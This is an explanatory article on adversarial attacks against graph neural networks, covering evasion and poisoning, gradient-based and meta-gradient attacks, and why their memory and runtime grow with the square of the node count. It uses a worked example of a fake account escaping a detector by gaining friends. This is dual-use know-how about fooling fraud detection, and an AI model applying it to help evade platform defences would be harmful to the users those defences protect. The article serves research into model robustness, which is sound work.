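# The computational cost of adversarial attacks on graph neural networks, and what limits them on large social graphs

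## What does an attack on a graph neural network change?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data structured as a network. It computes a prediction for each node from the features of that node and of the nodes linked to it. Researchers use GNNs to sort scientific papers by topic, predict what proteins do and detect fake accounts on social platforms. Because the prediction depends on the links, someone who can add or remove links can alter the prediction without changing the model. An adversarial attack on a GNN is a deliberate, usually small change of this kind.

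In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) presented what they describe as the first study of such attacks on graphs whose nodes carry features, and many more papers have followed. Most of the early work used graphs of fewer than 5,000 nodes. Finding the most damaging links takes computation, and the strongest early methods needed memory that grew with the square of the number of nodes. A large platform has hundreds of millions of accounts, but it is unclear whether its size protects it.

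### Accounts, links and averages

In a social graph, the nodes are accounts and the edges are relationships between them. An edge is directed if the relationship is one-way, like following someone, and undirected if it is mutual, like friendship. The examples here all use friendships. The number of accounts is n, the number of edges is m, and the average number of friends per account is d. The adjacency matrix A is an n × n table with a 1 in row i and column j if accounts i and j are friends, and a 0 otherwise.

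Platforms can use links to detect fake accounts because the person running an account does not fully control them. In their survey *Graph-based Fake Account Detection*, Safarpoor Dehkordi and Zehmakan (2025) point out that this person can write any profile and any posts, which generative AI makes easier, but cannot decide who accepts the account's friend requests. Many detection methods also assume homophily, the tendency of accounts to link to accounts of their own kind. This assumption is less reliable, since a large study of the Chinese social network Renren, cited in the survey, found fake accounts inside genuine communities. Links can still carry a lot of information. In *Friend or Faux*, Breuer (2020) described SybilEdge, an algorithm (not a GNN) that scores a new user by whom she sends friend requests to and how those people respond. On the Facebook network, it reached an AUC above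 0.9 for users who had sent only a few requests, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

A GNN uses the links through its layers. The plainest kind of layer replaces each node's values with the average of its own values and its neighbours'. Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017), in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, write it as

$$h_v^{k} = \sigma\left(W \cdot \text{mean}\left(\{h_v^{k-1}\} \cup \{h_u^{k-1} : u \in N(v)\}\right)\right)$$

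Here h is the list of numbers that the model holds for node v after layer k, N(v) is the set of v's neighbours, W is a matrix of weights learned in training, and σ is a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016) introduced the graph convolutional network (GCN), which most attack papers use as their test case. Its layer is nearly the same, but it scales down each neighbour's contribution according to the number of links at both ends, so a friend with thousands of friends counts for less than a friend with three.

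For a simple example, we can drop W and σ and give each account a score from 0 to 1 for how fake its profile looks. Suppose the platform flags an account when the average score of the account and its friends is at least 0.5. Account A scores 0.9 and has two friends, who score 0.8 and 0.7. The average is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.80, so the platform flags A. A's operator then gets two well-established accounts, both with a score of 0, to accept a friend request. The average falls to 2.4 / 5 = 0.48, and the platform no longer flags A, although its profile, its old friends and the model have not changed. With only one of the new friends, the average would have been 0.60, and the platform would still have flagged A.

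The trick takes more new friends when the account is well connected. An account with 100 friends and the same average of 0.80 would need 61 new friends with a score of 0 to fall below the threshold. Real GNNs show the same pattern. Ngo, Alom and colleagues re-ran seven attacks under one protocol in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026), with more than 453,000 experiments. On three citation networks, nodes with many links were misclassified only 5% to 28% of the time, even with no defence in place. Earlier papers had mostly missed this, partly because they chose targets at random or by the model's confidence, and partly because the usual test graphs have few links per node (about four in Cora, a citation network of 2,708 papers). Success rates from such graphs probably overstate what an attacker could do to a popular account.

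So far A's score depends only on A's friends. A second layer averages the averages, which brings in friends of friends. Suppose A's two friends, B (0.8) and C (0.7), have no other links. After one layer A scores 0.80, B scores 0.85 and C scores 0.80. After two layers A scores 0.82. If B then befriends an account D that scores 0, B's first-layer score drops to 0.57 and A's final score drops to 0.72, even though A has no link to D and its own links and features haven't changed. A node's receptive field is the set of nodes whose features or links can affect its prediction. Each further layer extends it by one hop, so two layers reach friends of friends and three reach their friends too. Zügner and colleagues therefore distinguish direct attacks, which change the target's own links or features, from influencer attacks, which work only through other nodes.

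### The attacker's problem as a formula

Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, state the problem in one line:

$$\max_{P \in \{0,1\}^{n \times n},\; \sum P \le \Delta} \; \mathcal{L}\left(f_\theta(A \oplus P,\, X)\right)$$

P is a table of the same shape as A, with a 1 for every pair that the attacker flips. The sign ⊕ means "exclusive or", so A ⊕ P removes an existing link or adds a missing one wherever P has a 1, and leaves the rest of A unchanged. X holds the node features, f is the GNN with parameters θ, and the loss L grows as the predictions get worse. The budget Δ caps the number of flips, and a friendship counts once even though it fills two cells of the table. In the example, A's operator had Δ = 2 and added two links.

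The choice of L affects how well an attack works. For a single target, Zügner and colleagues use the log-probability of the best wrong class minus the log-probability of the original class, which is positive exactly when the prediction has changed. For a whole graph, the attacker wants to lower accuracy, but accuracy changes in jumps and is flat between them, so its derivative can't guide the attack. Attackers therefore optimise a surrogate loss, a differentiable substitute for accuracy. This is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right class. Geisler and colleagues found that on large graphs cross-entropy often rose without accuracy falling, because the attack was using its budget on nodes that the model already misclassified.

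Δ is meant to keep the attack inconspicuous, but counting edges is a crude way to do that. Zügner and colleagues add a statistical test that the distribution of links per node still looks the same. They also let the attacker flip only pairs that include an attacker node, such as a hijacked account. The one-line formula allows a flip between any two accounts, even two strangers unrelated to the attacker, and ignores that a friend request must be accepted. Geisler and colleagues argue that defenders should measure this kind of worst case. That is fair, but a result in this setting does not show what a fraudster with a dozen accounts could achieve.

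In a network of 20,000 accounts, the formula lets the attacker flip any of about 200 million pairs (20,000 × 19,999 / 2). There are about 2 × 10^16 combinations of two flips and about 1.3 × 10^24 of three. A machine that tested a million altered graphs per second would need more than 600 years to try every combination of two. Yet 20,000 accounts is tiny for a social network. Geisler and colleagues complained in 2021 that researchers in this field often treated PubMed, a citation network of 19,717 papers, as large. They add that problems of this type are often NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that solves every case efficiently. An attacker therefore has to settle for a good set of flips and needs some way to find it.

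### When the attacker acts, on whom, and with what knowledge

The formula holds θ fixed. That describes evasion: the platform has trained its model, and the attacker changes the graph afterwards. In poisoning the attacker changes the graph first and the platform trains on the result, so θ itself depends on P. The attacker then faces a maximisation with a second optimisation inside it, because every candidate P implies a newly trained model:

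$$\theta^*(P) = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\left(\theta;\, A \oplus P,\, X\right)$$

Zügner and colleagues thought poisoning was more realistic, since many GNNs train on the same graph whose nodes they later classify. In *EvA*, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2025) instead train the model on one part of the graph and attack nodes outside it, because a model that has already trained on the clean graph can resist evasion perfectly just by memorising it. Poisoning is harder to compute but does at least as much damage. In the 2026 benchmark, Nettack, which Zügner and colleagues proposed, caused 27.8% of its targets to be misclassified with one flip under evasion and 32.5% under poisoning, averaged over three citation networks and four models.

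A local attack tries to change the model's prediction for one node, such as a fake account whose operator wants it to pass as real. A global attack tries to lower accuracy over many nodes, for example to make a whole detector useless, and draws on one shared budget. The attacker must then decide how to divide that budget, because flips used on an account whose prediction doesn't change are wasted. Under simplifying assumptions, Geisler and colleagues show that the attacker should start with nodes close to the decision boundary and move on from each one once the model misclassifies it.

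The terms for the attacker's knowledge are less settled. A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters, while a black-box attacker sees at most its outputs. Papers differ on what else a black-box attacker has. In the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs (2020)*, the attacker can also access the adjacency matrix and node features. Ngo and colleagues define a black-box attacker as one without the parameters or labels, and use "gray-box" for one who has the training data and labels but not the model. In *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2020) give their attacker the graph, features and labels, but still describe the approach as a practical black-box attack. These differences matter when comparing "black-box" results because few outsiders have a platform's full friendship graph.

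An attacker without the parameters can train a surrogate model to stand in for the real one, find the flips that cause errors in the surrogate, and make the same flips in the real graph. This works to the extent that the flips affect both models in the same way. Ngo and colleagues ran PR-BCD, a gradient attack, with a GCN as the surrogate. It beat Nettack in 10 of 15 evasion settings against GCNs, but it no longer did better than the fast gradient attack (FGA), a simpler method from 2018, against three other architectures.

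All these variants change the links among existing accounts. Node injection adds new accounts with their own links, and its computational demands are different.

### Why a gradient seems to help

A gradient attack treats each entry of A as a number that can take any value between 0 and 1, so the loss has a derivative with respect to each entry. Backpropagation, the procedure used to train neural networks, computes all of these derivatives in one backward pass. A large positive derivative for a missing link suggests that adding the link would raise the loss, and a large negative derivative for an existing link suggests that removing it would raise the loss. With 20,000 accounts, the attacker can rank 200 million single flips with about as much computation as one training step, while trying each flip would take 200 million runs of the model. *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data (2018)*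 introduced an early method of this type, GradArgmax, which greedily selects the edges with the largest gradients.

In the averaging example, the slope ranks the possible links correctly but overestimates their effects. If A gains a link of strength a to an account with score s, its average becomes (2.4 + a·s) / (3 + a). The slope at a = 0 is (s − 0.8) / 3, so accounts with a score of 0 rank first. The slope predicts a drop of 0.27 for one such link, but the real drop is 0.20. For two links, it predicts 0.53, but the real drop is 0.32. These errors arise because a derivative describes an infinitesimally small change, while a flip changes an entry as much as possible.

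With real GNNs, the ranking itself can fail. Akhondzadeh and colleagues plotted the loss of a GNN as two entries of the matrix vary. In some cases, the gradient pointed to a decrease but the flip increased the loss. In others, each of two flips lowered the loss alone, but the two together raised it. Flips can depend on each other because one flip can change whether another affects the prediction. For example, a link between two accounts far outside A's receptive field has a derivative of exactly zero for A's prediction, so it ranks among the useless flips. Once A befriends one of the two, that link starts to matter. An attack that recomputes the gradient after every flip can catch this, but an attack that takes the top Δ from a single ranking cannot.

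Zügner and colleagues called gradients suboptimal for discrete data in 2018, and built Nettack to score candidate changes on a simplified, linear GNN. Later results suggest that they were right but that the problem has only a modest effect in practice, at least for a single flip. In the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, six optimised attacks on a GCN trained on Cora, including Nettack and several gradient attacks, caused between 26% and 32% misclassification with one flip under evasion. A naive baseline that picks edges by node degree and features, with no gradient or surrogate model, caused 13%.

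The ranking covers only the entries that the computer stores. Dense storage keeps every entry of A, including zeros, which for 20,000 accounts is 400 million numbers. Sparse storage keeps only the nonzero entries, and social and citation graphs are almost all zeros. PubMed, for example, has 44,338 links among some 194 million pairs, fewer than one in 4,000. Kipf and Welling's GCN uses sparse storage, so its memory use grows in proportion to the number of edges. An attacker who also uses sparse storage gets derivatives only for existing links. Li and colleagues describe this as the limit of GradArgmax, which stores the graph sparsely and so can only delete edges. GradArgmax would not help account A's operator, because neither of the links that saved the account existed when the attack began.

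## Why do memory and runtime grow with the square of the number of accounts?

To choose which friendships to add, a gradient attack needs a derivative for each pair of accounts that are not yet friends. A network of n accounts has about n²/2 pairs, and almost none of them are friends. Each derivative is quick to compute, but the attack has to compute one for every pair, so runtime grows with n². Memory also grows with n² in most attacks, because they store a number for each pair.

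### The gradient for one pair of accounts

The simplest case is a GNN with a single linear layer, Z = AXW, in which each account also counts as its own friend. XW turns the features of each account j into a short list of numbers, one per class, which we can call h_j. Multiplying by A then adds up the lists of an account's friends:

$$z_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, h_j$$

Let g_i be the derivative of the loss L with respect to z_i, which measures how fast the loss rises as each number in account i's output rises. The entry A_ij affects the loss only through z_i, where it multiplies h_j, so the chain rule gives

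$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{ij}} = g_i \cdot h_j$$

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. The first list belongs to account i and the second to account j. The product doesn't require i and j to be friends, so two strangers also have a derivative. In an undirected graph, a friendship fills two cells of the matrix, so its derivative is the sum g_i · h_j + g_j · h_i.

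The fake-account detector from the earlier example fits this form, with h_j equal to j's score minus 0.5. The detector flags an account when the average score is at least 0.5, which happens exactly when these h_j values add up to at least zero. For account A, the total is 0.9, with 0.4 from A itself and 0.3 and 0.2 from its friends B and C.

A's operator wants this total to fall, so the loss is −z_A and its derivative for a link from A to j is −h_j. The derivative is +0.5 for a well-established account with a score of 0. It is −0.3 for the existing friendship with B, so ending that friendship would raise the loss by 0.3. The derivatives give the exact effects because the model now adds scores instead of averaging them. Two new friends with a score of 0 lower the total from 0.9 to −0.1, and the platform no longer flags A.

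Real GNNs are more complicated, but the derivative keeps this structure. If the layer averages, the derivative also has to correct for the growing number of friends, which is where the slope (s − 0.8)/3 in the earlier example came from. A second linear layer adds a second product:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{ij}} = g_i \cdot \Big(\sum_k A_{jk} h_k\Big) + \Big(\sum_k A_{ik} g_k\Big) \cdot h_j$$

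The first term measures how gaining j's friends as friends of friends affects i. The second measures how gaining j as a friend of a friend affects i's friends. A non-linear function between the layers changes the numbers, but each layer still contributes one product of a list for i and a list for j.

If the attacker targets only account A, g is zero for every other account, so in the one-layer model only the n pairs that include A have a nonzero derivative. An attack on the accuracy of the whole model can't skip the other pairs, because nearly every account affects the loss.

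PubMed's papers fall into three classes, so each derivative in the one-layer model takes three multiplications. The g's and h's total about 118,000 numbers, and they determine the derivatives for all 389 million entries of A. An attacker who wants only the single best flip therefore doesn't need to store n² derivatives, because they could compute the products in batches and remember the best pair so far.

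Given a dense adjacency matrix A, backpropagation in standard software writes out a full matrix of derivatives of the same shape. Geisler and colleagues conclude that there is no simple way to make the existing attacks sparse, because each possible edge needs an explicit entry before the program can return its gradient.

Working in batches would save memory but not time, because an exhaustive search still has to compute every product. Geisler and colleagues cite a 2020 attack by Feng and others that splits the graph into parts. It needs less memory, but its runtime still grows with n².

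A backward pass over all pairs of accounts takes much longer than one of the platform's own training steps, unless the model also trains on the dense matrix, in which case the two take about the same time. With sparse storage, a GCN layer on PubMed processes 88,648 entries, two for each link, while an attack on the full matrix processes about 4,400 times as many.

### Why sparse storage only finds links to delete

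Backpropagation computes derivatives only with respect to numbers that the program stores. Sparse storage leaves out pairs of unconnected accounts, so backpropagation can't compute the derivatives for those pairs, even though those derivatives exist mathematically.

That is why GradArgmax, which Li and colleagues describe as running on a surrogate GCN, can only delete links. With this restriction, its memory use grows with the number of links, as the GCN's does, rather than with the square of the number of accounts.

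In the earlier example, no deletion would stop the platform from flagging account A, however large the budget. Dropping B leaves the average at 0.80, the mean of the remaining 0.9 and 0.7. Dropping C raises it to 0.85, and dropping both leaves only A's own score of 0.9.

Other targets are easier to attack by deletion, such as a node that gets its correct label mostly from one or two neighbours. But attacks that can either add or delete links mostly add them. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, counted the changes that their attack, Metattack, made to Cora-ML, a citation network of 2,810 papers. About 81% of the changes were new links, including 71% that were between papers of different classes. Only 15% were deletions within a class. This fits with homophily, because a link between classes misleads a model that relies on nodes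 linking to their own class. An attacker also has far more links to add than to delete, with more than 19,000 possible additions for an average PubMed paper and between four and five possible deletions.

An attacker could make the program hold a variable for a missing link by storing its zero explicitly. In the sparse format that Geisler and colleagues use, each entry takes 20 bytes: 8 for the row number, 8 for the column number and 4 for the value. A dense matrix needs only the 4 bytes for the value, because an entry's position identifies its row and column. Storing every pair of PubMed nodes in the sparse format would therefore take 7.8 GB, compared with 1.56 GB in a dense matrix. The sparse format saves memory only if the attacker stores a small share of the pairs, as PR-BCD does.

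### Changing every pair a little, or one pair at a time

With a dense matrix, an attacker has all n² derivatives and must turn them into at most Δ flips. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, do this with projected gradient descent (PGD). They give each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs a variable p between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability of flipping that pair. Each step moves every variable in the direction that raises the attacker's loss. (Xu and colleagues write the problem as a minimisation, which only reverses the signs.)

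After such a step, some variables may lie outside the range from 0 to 1, and together they may exceed the budget. The attack therefore replaces them with the closest set of values that satisfies both limits. This is the projection. Xu and colleagues prove that it has a simple form. If clipping the new values a to the range from 0 to 1 already brings their sum within Δ, nothing more needs to happen. Otherwise the attack subtracts the same number μ from every value before clipping, with μ chosen so that the sum is exactly Δ:

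$$p = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}(a - \mu), \qquad \sum p = \Delta$$

Suppose Δ = 1 and a gradient step produces the values 1.3, 0.6, 0.4 and −0.1 for four pairs. Clipping alone gives 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0, which add up to 2. Subtracting μ = 0.45 before clipping gives 0.85, 0.15, 0 and 0, which add up to 1. The attack finds μ by bisection, repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. In this example, reducing the error below 0.00001 takes about 18 halvings. Each halving requires a new sum over all the pairs, so on a real graph the projection alone takes many passes over them.

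At the end, the attacker must convert the probabilities into whole flips. They draw several random sets, including each pair with its probability p, then discard the sets that exceed the budget and keep the remaining one with the highest loss. According to Geisler and colleagues, Xu and colleagues make 20 draws. Since all 20 can exceed the budget, Geisler and colleagues replace the first with the Δ pairs that have the highest probabilities.

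During the attack, the GNN works on a graph with fractional links, such as a link of weight 0.15 between two accounts that are not connected in the original graph. Xu and colleagues write the altered matrix as A + C∘S, where A is the original adjacency matrix, S holds the variables, C is +1 for a missing link and −1 for an existing one, and ∘ multiplies entry by entry. A gradient step can give any missing link a positive weight, so a standard implementation treats the altered graph as dense, and even the model's forward pass loses the benefit of sparse storage. For n accounts, memory grows with n², and E steps take time proportional to E·n².

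Zügner and Günnemann reject fractional updates because the resulting dense matrices are inefficient to handle. They instead use the usual greedy method of flipping one pair at a time. The attacker computes the gradient, reverses its sign for existing links, which can only be removed, then flips the pair with the highest score and repeats. The adjacency matrix stays sparse because each entry is still 0 or 1. But the gradient has an entry for every pair, and the attacker computes it once for each of the Δ flips, so the time is proportional to Δ·n².

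Researchers usually set the budget Δ as a share of the existing links, so the size of the graph determines whether E·n² or Δ·n² is larger. On PubMed, a budget of one per cent of the links is 443 flips, so greedy flipping takes about as much computation as a PGD attack with 500 steps. On the arXiv citation network, which has 169,343 papers and about 1.17 million links, the same percentage is 11,662 flips, which take 23 times as much computation as 500 PGD steps. If the number of links per node stays the same as a graph grows, Δ grows in proportion to n, and the time for greedy flipping grows in proportion to n³.

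Greedy flipping is simpler than PGD but about as effective, at least against a plain GCN. Xu and colleagues reported in 2019 that PGD outperformed the best attacks of the time with the same budget. When Geisler and colleagues compared the two methods on Cora-ML in 2021, changing 10% of the links reduced a GCN's accuracy from 82.7% to 66.2% with PGD and to 64.1% with greedy flipping. PGD did better against several other architectures. A greedy attack rarely reverses a flip, while PGD can keep adjusting all its probabilities until the end.

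The loss had a larger effect than the choice between greedy flipping and PGD. Greedy flipping lowered accuracy to only 73.6% with ordinary cross-entropy, but to 64.1% when Geisler and colleagues used masked cross-entropy, which ignores nodes the model already misclassifies. Masking did not help PGD, which lowered accuracy to 72.0% with ordinary cross-entropy and 73.6% with masked cross-entropy.

They trace this to the projection. Once the model misclassifies a node, the flips responsible stop receiving gradient, but the projection keeps subtracting μ from their probabilities until the node returns to its correct class. PGD reached 66.2% with a different loss, the hyperbolic tangent of the margin between the highest-scoring wrong class and the correct one. This loss still rewards the attack for pushing a node somewhat past the decision boundary. Neither loss changes how memory and runtime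 grow with n, so an attacker who chooses the wrong one can waste most of a very large computation.

### Why poisoning costs more

A poisoning attacker has to predict what the model will learn from the altered graph. Metattack, by Zügner and Günnemann, does this by differentiating through the training process. It treats the links as a hyperparameter, a setting fixed before training starts, and calculates how the loss after training would change if one link were slightly stronger.

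The attacker does not know the target model. They train a surrogate instead, a two-layer GCN without the non-linear function between its layers, so that its only parameters are one matrix of weights. Training starts from random weights θ₀ and takes T steps of gradient descent with learning rate α:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \alpha \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\theta_t; A)$$

Every step uses A, so the final weights θ_T depend on A as well. The derivative of the attacker's loss after training, which Zügner and Günnemann call the meta-gradient, therefore has two parts:

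$$\nabla_A^{\text{meta}} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A} + \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta_T} \cdot \frac{d\theta_T}{dA}$$

The first part is the ordinary gradient from an evasion attack, with the weights held fixed. The second part measures how changing A would have changed the trained weights. The full derivative dθ_T/dA has one number for each pair of a weight and an entry of A. This small surrogate has 1,500 weights, so on PubMed the derivative has about 580 billion numbers.

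Backpropagation avoids writing it out by working backwards from the last training step to the first. Each step backwards takes time proportional to n². It also needs the weights from that step, so the attack must store all T versions. One meta-gradient therefore takes time proportional to T·n² and memory proportional to n² + T·|θ|, where |θ| is the number of weights.

The stored weights add a modest amount of memory. With T = 100, which Zügner and Günnemann used in their main experiments, they come to about 2 million numbers on Cora-ML, where the matrix has 7.9 million entries, and 150,000 on PubMed, where it has 389 million. Time is the bigger problem because Metattack makes one flip per meta-gradient and then retrains the surrogate from new random weights. Making Δ flips therefore takes time proportional to Δ·T·n². Changing 5% of the links in Cora-ML takes 399 flips and almost 40,000 training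 steps, each with a matching backward step.

Zügner and Günnemann also tried cheaper gradients. The first-order gradient drops the second part of the formula and treats the final weights as fixed. Another approximation adds up the ordinary gradients from every training step, and so takes some account of training without storing the weights or computing second derivatives. These are the shares of unlabelled papers that a GCN misclassified after training on the altered graph, with 5% of the links changed:

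| Gradient | Memory | Cora-ML | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 16.6% | 28.5% |
| First-order | n² | 17.2% | 28.3% |
| Sum over training steps (training labels only) | n² | 21.8% | 31.9% |
| Full meta-gradient (with predicted labels) | n² + T·\|θ\| | 24.5% | 34.6% |

The first-order attack barely worked, so at least in these experiments the attacker could not skip the training. Another test helps explain why. The researchers changed 25% of the links in Cora-ML and swapped the weights between models trained on the clean and altered graphs. Weights from the clean graph lost little accuracy on the altered one, while weights from the altered graph did badly even on the clean one. The attack did most of its damage by making the model learn bad weights, an effect the first-order gradient leaves out.

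An attacker can reduce T, the number of training steps. With 10 steps instead of 100, the full meta-gradient did more damage on Cora-ML (29.7% misclassified) but less on Citeseer (29.9%). Shrinking the graph also reduces computation, but it risks weakening the attack more. To test an attacker with limited knowledge, Zügner and Günnemann ran Metattack on a subgraph with 30% of the nodes, whose matrix has 9% as many entries. After changes to 10% of the links, the GCN misclassified 21.2% of papers on Cora-ML, compared with 34.5% when the attack used the whole graph. On Citeseer, the subgraph attack had almost no effect on the GCN.

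Xu and colleagues have a method that needs less computation when the model retrains. It alternates between a training step, which adjusts the weights to the current graph, and a PGD step, which adjusts the probabilities to the current weights. The method never retrains the surrogate from scratch, so E rounds, each with one training step, take time proportional to E·n² in total. But each PGD step treats the current weights as fixed, so it doesn't account for how the links would affect later training.

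None of these methods avoids the n² entries. Zügner and Günnemann estimated in 2019 that Metattack could run on graphs of roughly 20,000 nodes with an ordinary graphics card (GPU). The largest graph they attacked was PubMed, which is just below that limit, and they used an approximate gradient and T = 30 for it. Changing 5% of the links raised the misclassification rate of a GCN from 13.8% to 16.4%. A baseline that made random changes, but used every paper's true class, reached 15.3%. As future work, they suggested ruling out unpromising pairs of nodes before computing gradients.

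### From PubMed to Facebook

Geisler and colleagues calculated how much memory the adjacency matrix alone takes on graphs of different sizes, using 4 bytes per entry for dense storage and 20 bytes per entry for sparse storage. Products is a network of goods sold on Amazon, and Papers100M is a citation network. A terabyte (TB) is a thousand gigabytes, and a petabyte (PB) is a million gigabytes. The last column divides the dense size by the sparse size.

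| Graph | Nodes | Dense | Sparse | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 19,717 | 1.56 GB | 1.77 MB | 880 |
| arXiv | 169,343 | 114.71 GB | 23.32 MB | 4,900 |
| Products | 2.4 million | 23.99 TB | 2.47 GB | 9,700 |
| Papers100M | 111 million | 49.34 PB | 32.31 GB | 1.5 million |

For a graph with n nodes and d links per node, the dense matrix takes 4n² bytes and the sparse one 20nd, so the dense matrix is n/(5d) times as large. This ratio grows with n unless d grows just as fast. Papers100M has about 5,600 times as many nodes as PubMed but only about three times as many links per node. Its sparse matrix would fit in the memory of a good desktop computer, while its dense matrix would fill thousands of large hard drives.

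An attack needs several times as much memory as the dense matrix. Geisler and colleagues report that an attack on PubMed needs around 20 GB, about 13 times the size of its dense matrix. A direct implementation of Xu and colleagues' formula stores A, C, S, the product C∘S, the altered matrix and a version of it scaled by the number of links, along with gradients for several of these. Each has n² entries. Geisler and colleagues estimate that an attack would need about 1 TB for arXiv and roughly an exabyte (a billion gigabytes) for Papers100M. They extrapolated both figures from smaller graphs because nobody could run the attack at those sizes.

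The team did most of its work on a GPU with 11 GB of memory, on which most earlier attacks and defences could barely handle PubMed. This roughly matches the limit of 20,000 nodes that Zügner and Günnemann estimated two years earlier.

Better hardware raises the limit slowly, because a graph with twice as many nodes needs four times the memory. If 20,000 nodes take 20 GB, then 200,000 nodes, enough to cover arXiv, take 2 TB, and 2 million nodes, slightly fewer than Products has, take 200 TB. Storing each undirected pair once halves the memory, and so does using 2 bytes per number instead of 4, but together these savings only double the number of nodes the same machine can handle.

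A real social network is far beyond this range. *The Anatomy of the Facebook Social Graph* (2011) covers all 721 million people active on Facebook in May 2011, who had 68.7 billion friendships, or an average of about 190 friends each. *Four Degrees of Separation* (Backstrom, Boldi and colleagues, 2011) studies the same network and rounds the number of friendships to 69 billion.

The dense matrix for this network has 5.2 × 10^17 entries and would take 2.1 exabytes of memory at 4 bytes each. Sparse storage, with two 20-byte entries for each friendship, takes about 2.7 TB, roughly 760,000 times less. If an attack again needed around ten times as much memory as the dense matrix, it would take about 20 exabytes. A network with three times as many users would need nine times as much memory.

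Backstrom and colleagues also compressed the graph by using the way friendships cluster. This saves space when storing a list of friendships, because the links follow a pattern. It helps a gradient attack much less, because the attack needs a separate value for each pair of accounts that are not friends.

The runtime would be impractical even with unlimited memory. Facebook's users formed 2.6 × 10^17 pairs. A machine that computed derivatives for a trillion pairs per second would need three days for a single gradient and about four years for the 500 steps of a PGD attack. Greedy flipping with a budget of 1% of all friendships would take 687 million gradients, or more than five million years. Either method would flip at most one in 380 million of the pairs it considered.

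## Can a gradient attack on a whole graph avoid the full matrix?

Almost all the computation in a dense attack goes to pairs that the attacker never flips. With a budget of 1% of the links on arXiv, PGD computes derivatives for 14.3 billion pairs at every step and flips at most 11,662 of them at the end. An attacker who accepts missing some good pairs can look at random samples instead, so that memory depends on the sample size rather than on n².

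Geisler and colleagues used this idea to build two attacks. They ran the better known one, Projected Randomized Block Coordinate Descent (PR-BCD), on Products, a graph with more than 100 times as many nodes as PubMed. Researchers still compare new attacks with PR-BCD. Akhondzadeh and colleagues compared it with their gradient-free attack, EvA, in 2025, and Ngo and colleagues included it in their 2026 benchmark.

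### Keeping only a block of pairs

PGD stores a flip probability for every pair. PR-BCD stores one for only b pairs at a time, called the block, and leaves every other pair as it is. It adapts block coordinate descent, an older optimisation method that updates a few variables at a time. The usual form of that method would save computation but not much memory, because it has to store the values of the variables outside the current block. PR-BCD can discard those values because the attacker will flip at most Δ pairs, so nearly all of them would end up at zero anyway.

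The attack works as follows:

1. Draw b pairs at random and give each a flip probability of almost zero.
2. Run the GNN on the graph with these fractional changes, and compute the derivative of the loss with respect to each of the b probabilities.
3. Move each probability in the direction that raises the loss. Then project, as in PGD, so that every probability lies between 0 and 1 and their sum is at most Δ.
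4. Drop the pairs whose probability is now zero and draw new ones in their place. If more than half of the pairs are above zero, drop the lower half of the block.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds, or epochs. Then stop drawing new pairs and fine-tune the remaining probabilities with ever smaller steps.
6. Turn the probabilities into whole flips. Try the Δ most probable pairs first and then several random draws, as PGD does, and keep the set that gives the highest loss within the budget.

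Steps 2 and 3 amount to one update:

$$p \leftarrow \Pi_\Delta\left(p + \alpha \, \nabla_p \, \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(A \oplus p,\, X))\right)$$

Here p is the list of b probabilities, α is the step size and Π_Δ is the projection. When the probabilities are fractional, ⊕ adds each one to its link's value if the link is missing and subtracts it if the link exists.

The earlier projection example, with b = 4 and Δ = 1, can serve as one round of PR-BCD. A gradient step gave four pairs the values 1.3, 0.6, 0.4 and −0.1, and the projection turned them into 0.85, 0.15, 0 and 0. PR-BCD now replaces the last two pairs with new ones. Suppose the next step moves the old pairs to 0.95 and 0.20, and the new ones to 0.70 and −0.20. The projection subtracts 0.325 from each and sets negative results to 0, which leaves 0.625, 0, 0.375 and 0. One new pair has displaced an old one. The other drops out after a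 single gradient step, as most pairs do, although a pair can stay in the block for hundreds of epochs.

The attack never needs a list of all the pairs. *Source code for torch_geometric.contrib.nn.models.rbcd_attack*, which implements both attacks in the popular open-source GNN library PyTorch Geometric, numbers the pairs from 0 to n(n − 1)/2 − 1. It draws b random numbers in that range and converts each into a row and a column with a formula. The code allows duplicates and deletes them afterwards, because drawing without repeats is slow on a GPU when the program has memory for only b numbers. A block of 10 million pairs on arXiv loses about 3,500 this way.

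With fractional links, a set of half-flips may raise the loss when no set of whole flips does. PyTorch Geometric therefore runs the GNN a second time in each epoch, with the Δ most probable pairs fully flipped, and saves the block that did best. The model must also accept weighted links and be differentiable with respect to those weights. A GCN meets both conditions, but some other architectures need changes first.

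### Flipping greedily

The other attack, Greedy Randomized Block Coordinate Descent (GR-BCD), makes whole flips from the start. In each of E epochs, it draws a block, computes the derivatives and flips the Δ/E pairs with the highest scores. It needs no step size, projection or final random draw. Greedy flipping on the dense matrix takes Δ rounds if it flips one pair at a time, whereas GR-BCD takes E rounds regardless of the budget.

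GR-BCD can also use a smaller block than PR-BCD. PR-BCD takes all its final flips from one block, so b has to exceed Δ, while GR-BCD only needs b to be at least Δ/E. At that minimum, GR-BCD would flip every pair it drew and the derivatives would make no difference, so a useful block has to be much larger than Δ/E. Geisler and colleagues used the same block sizes for both attacks.

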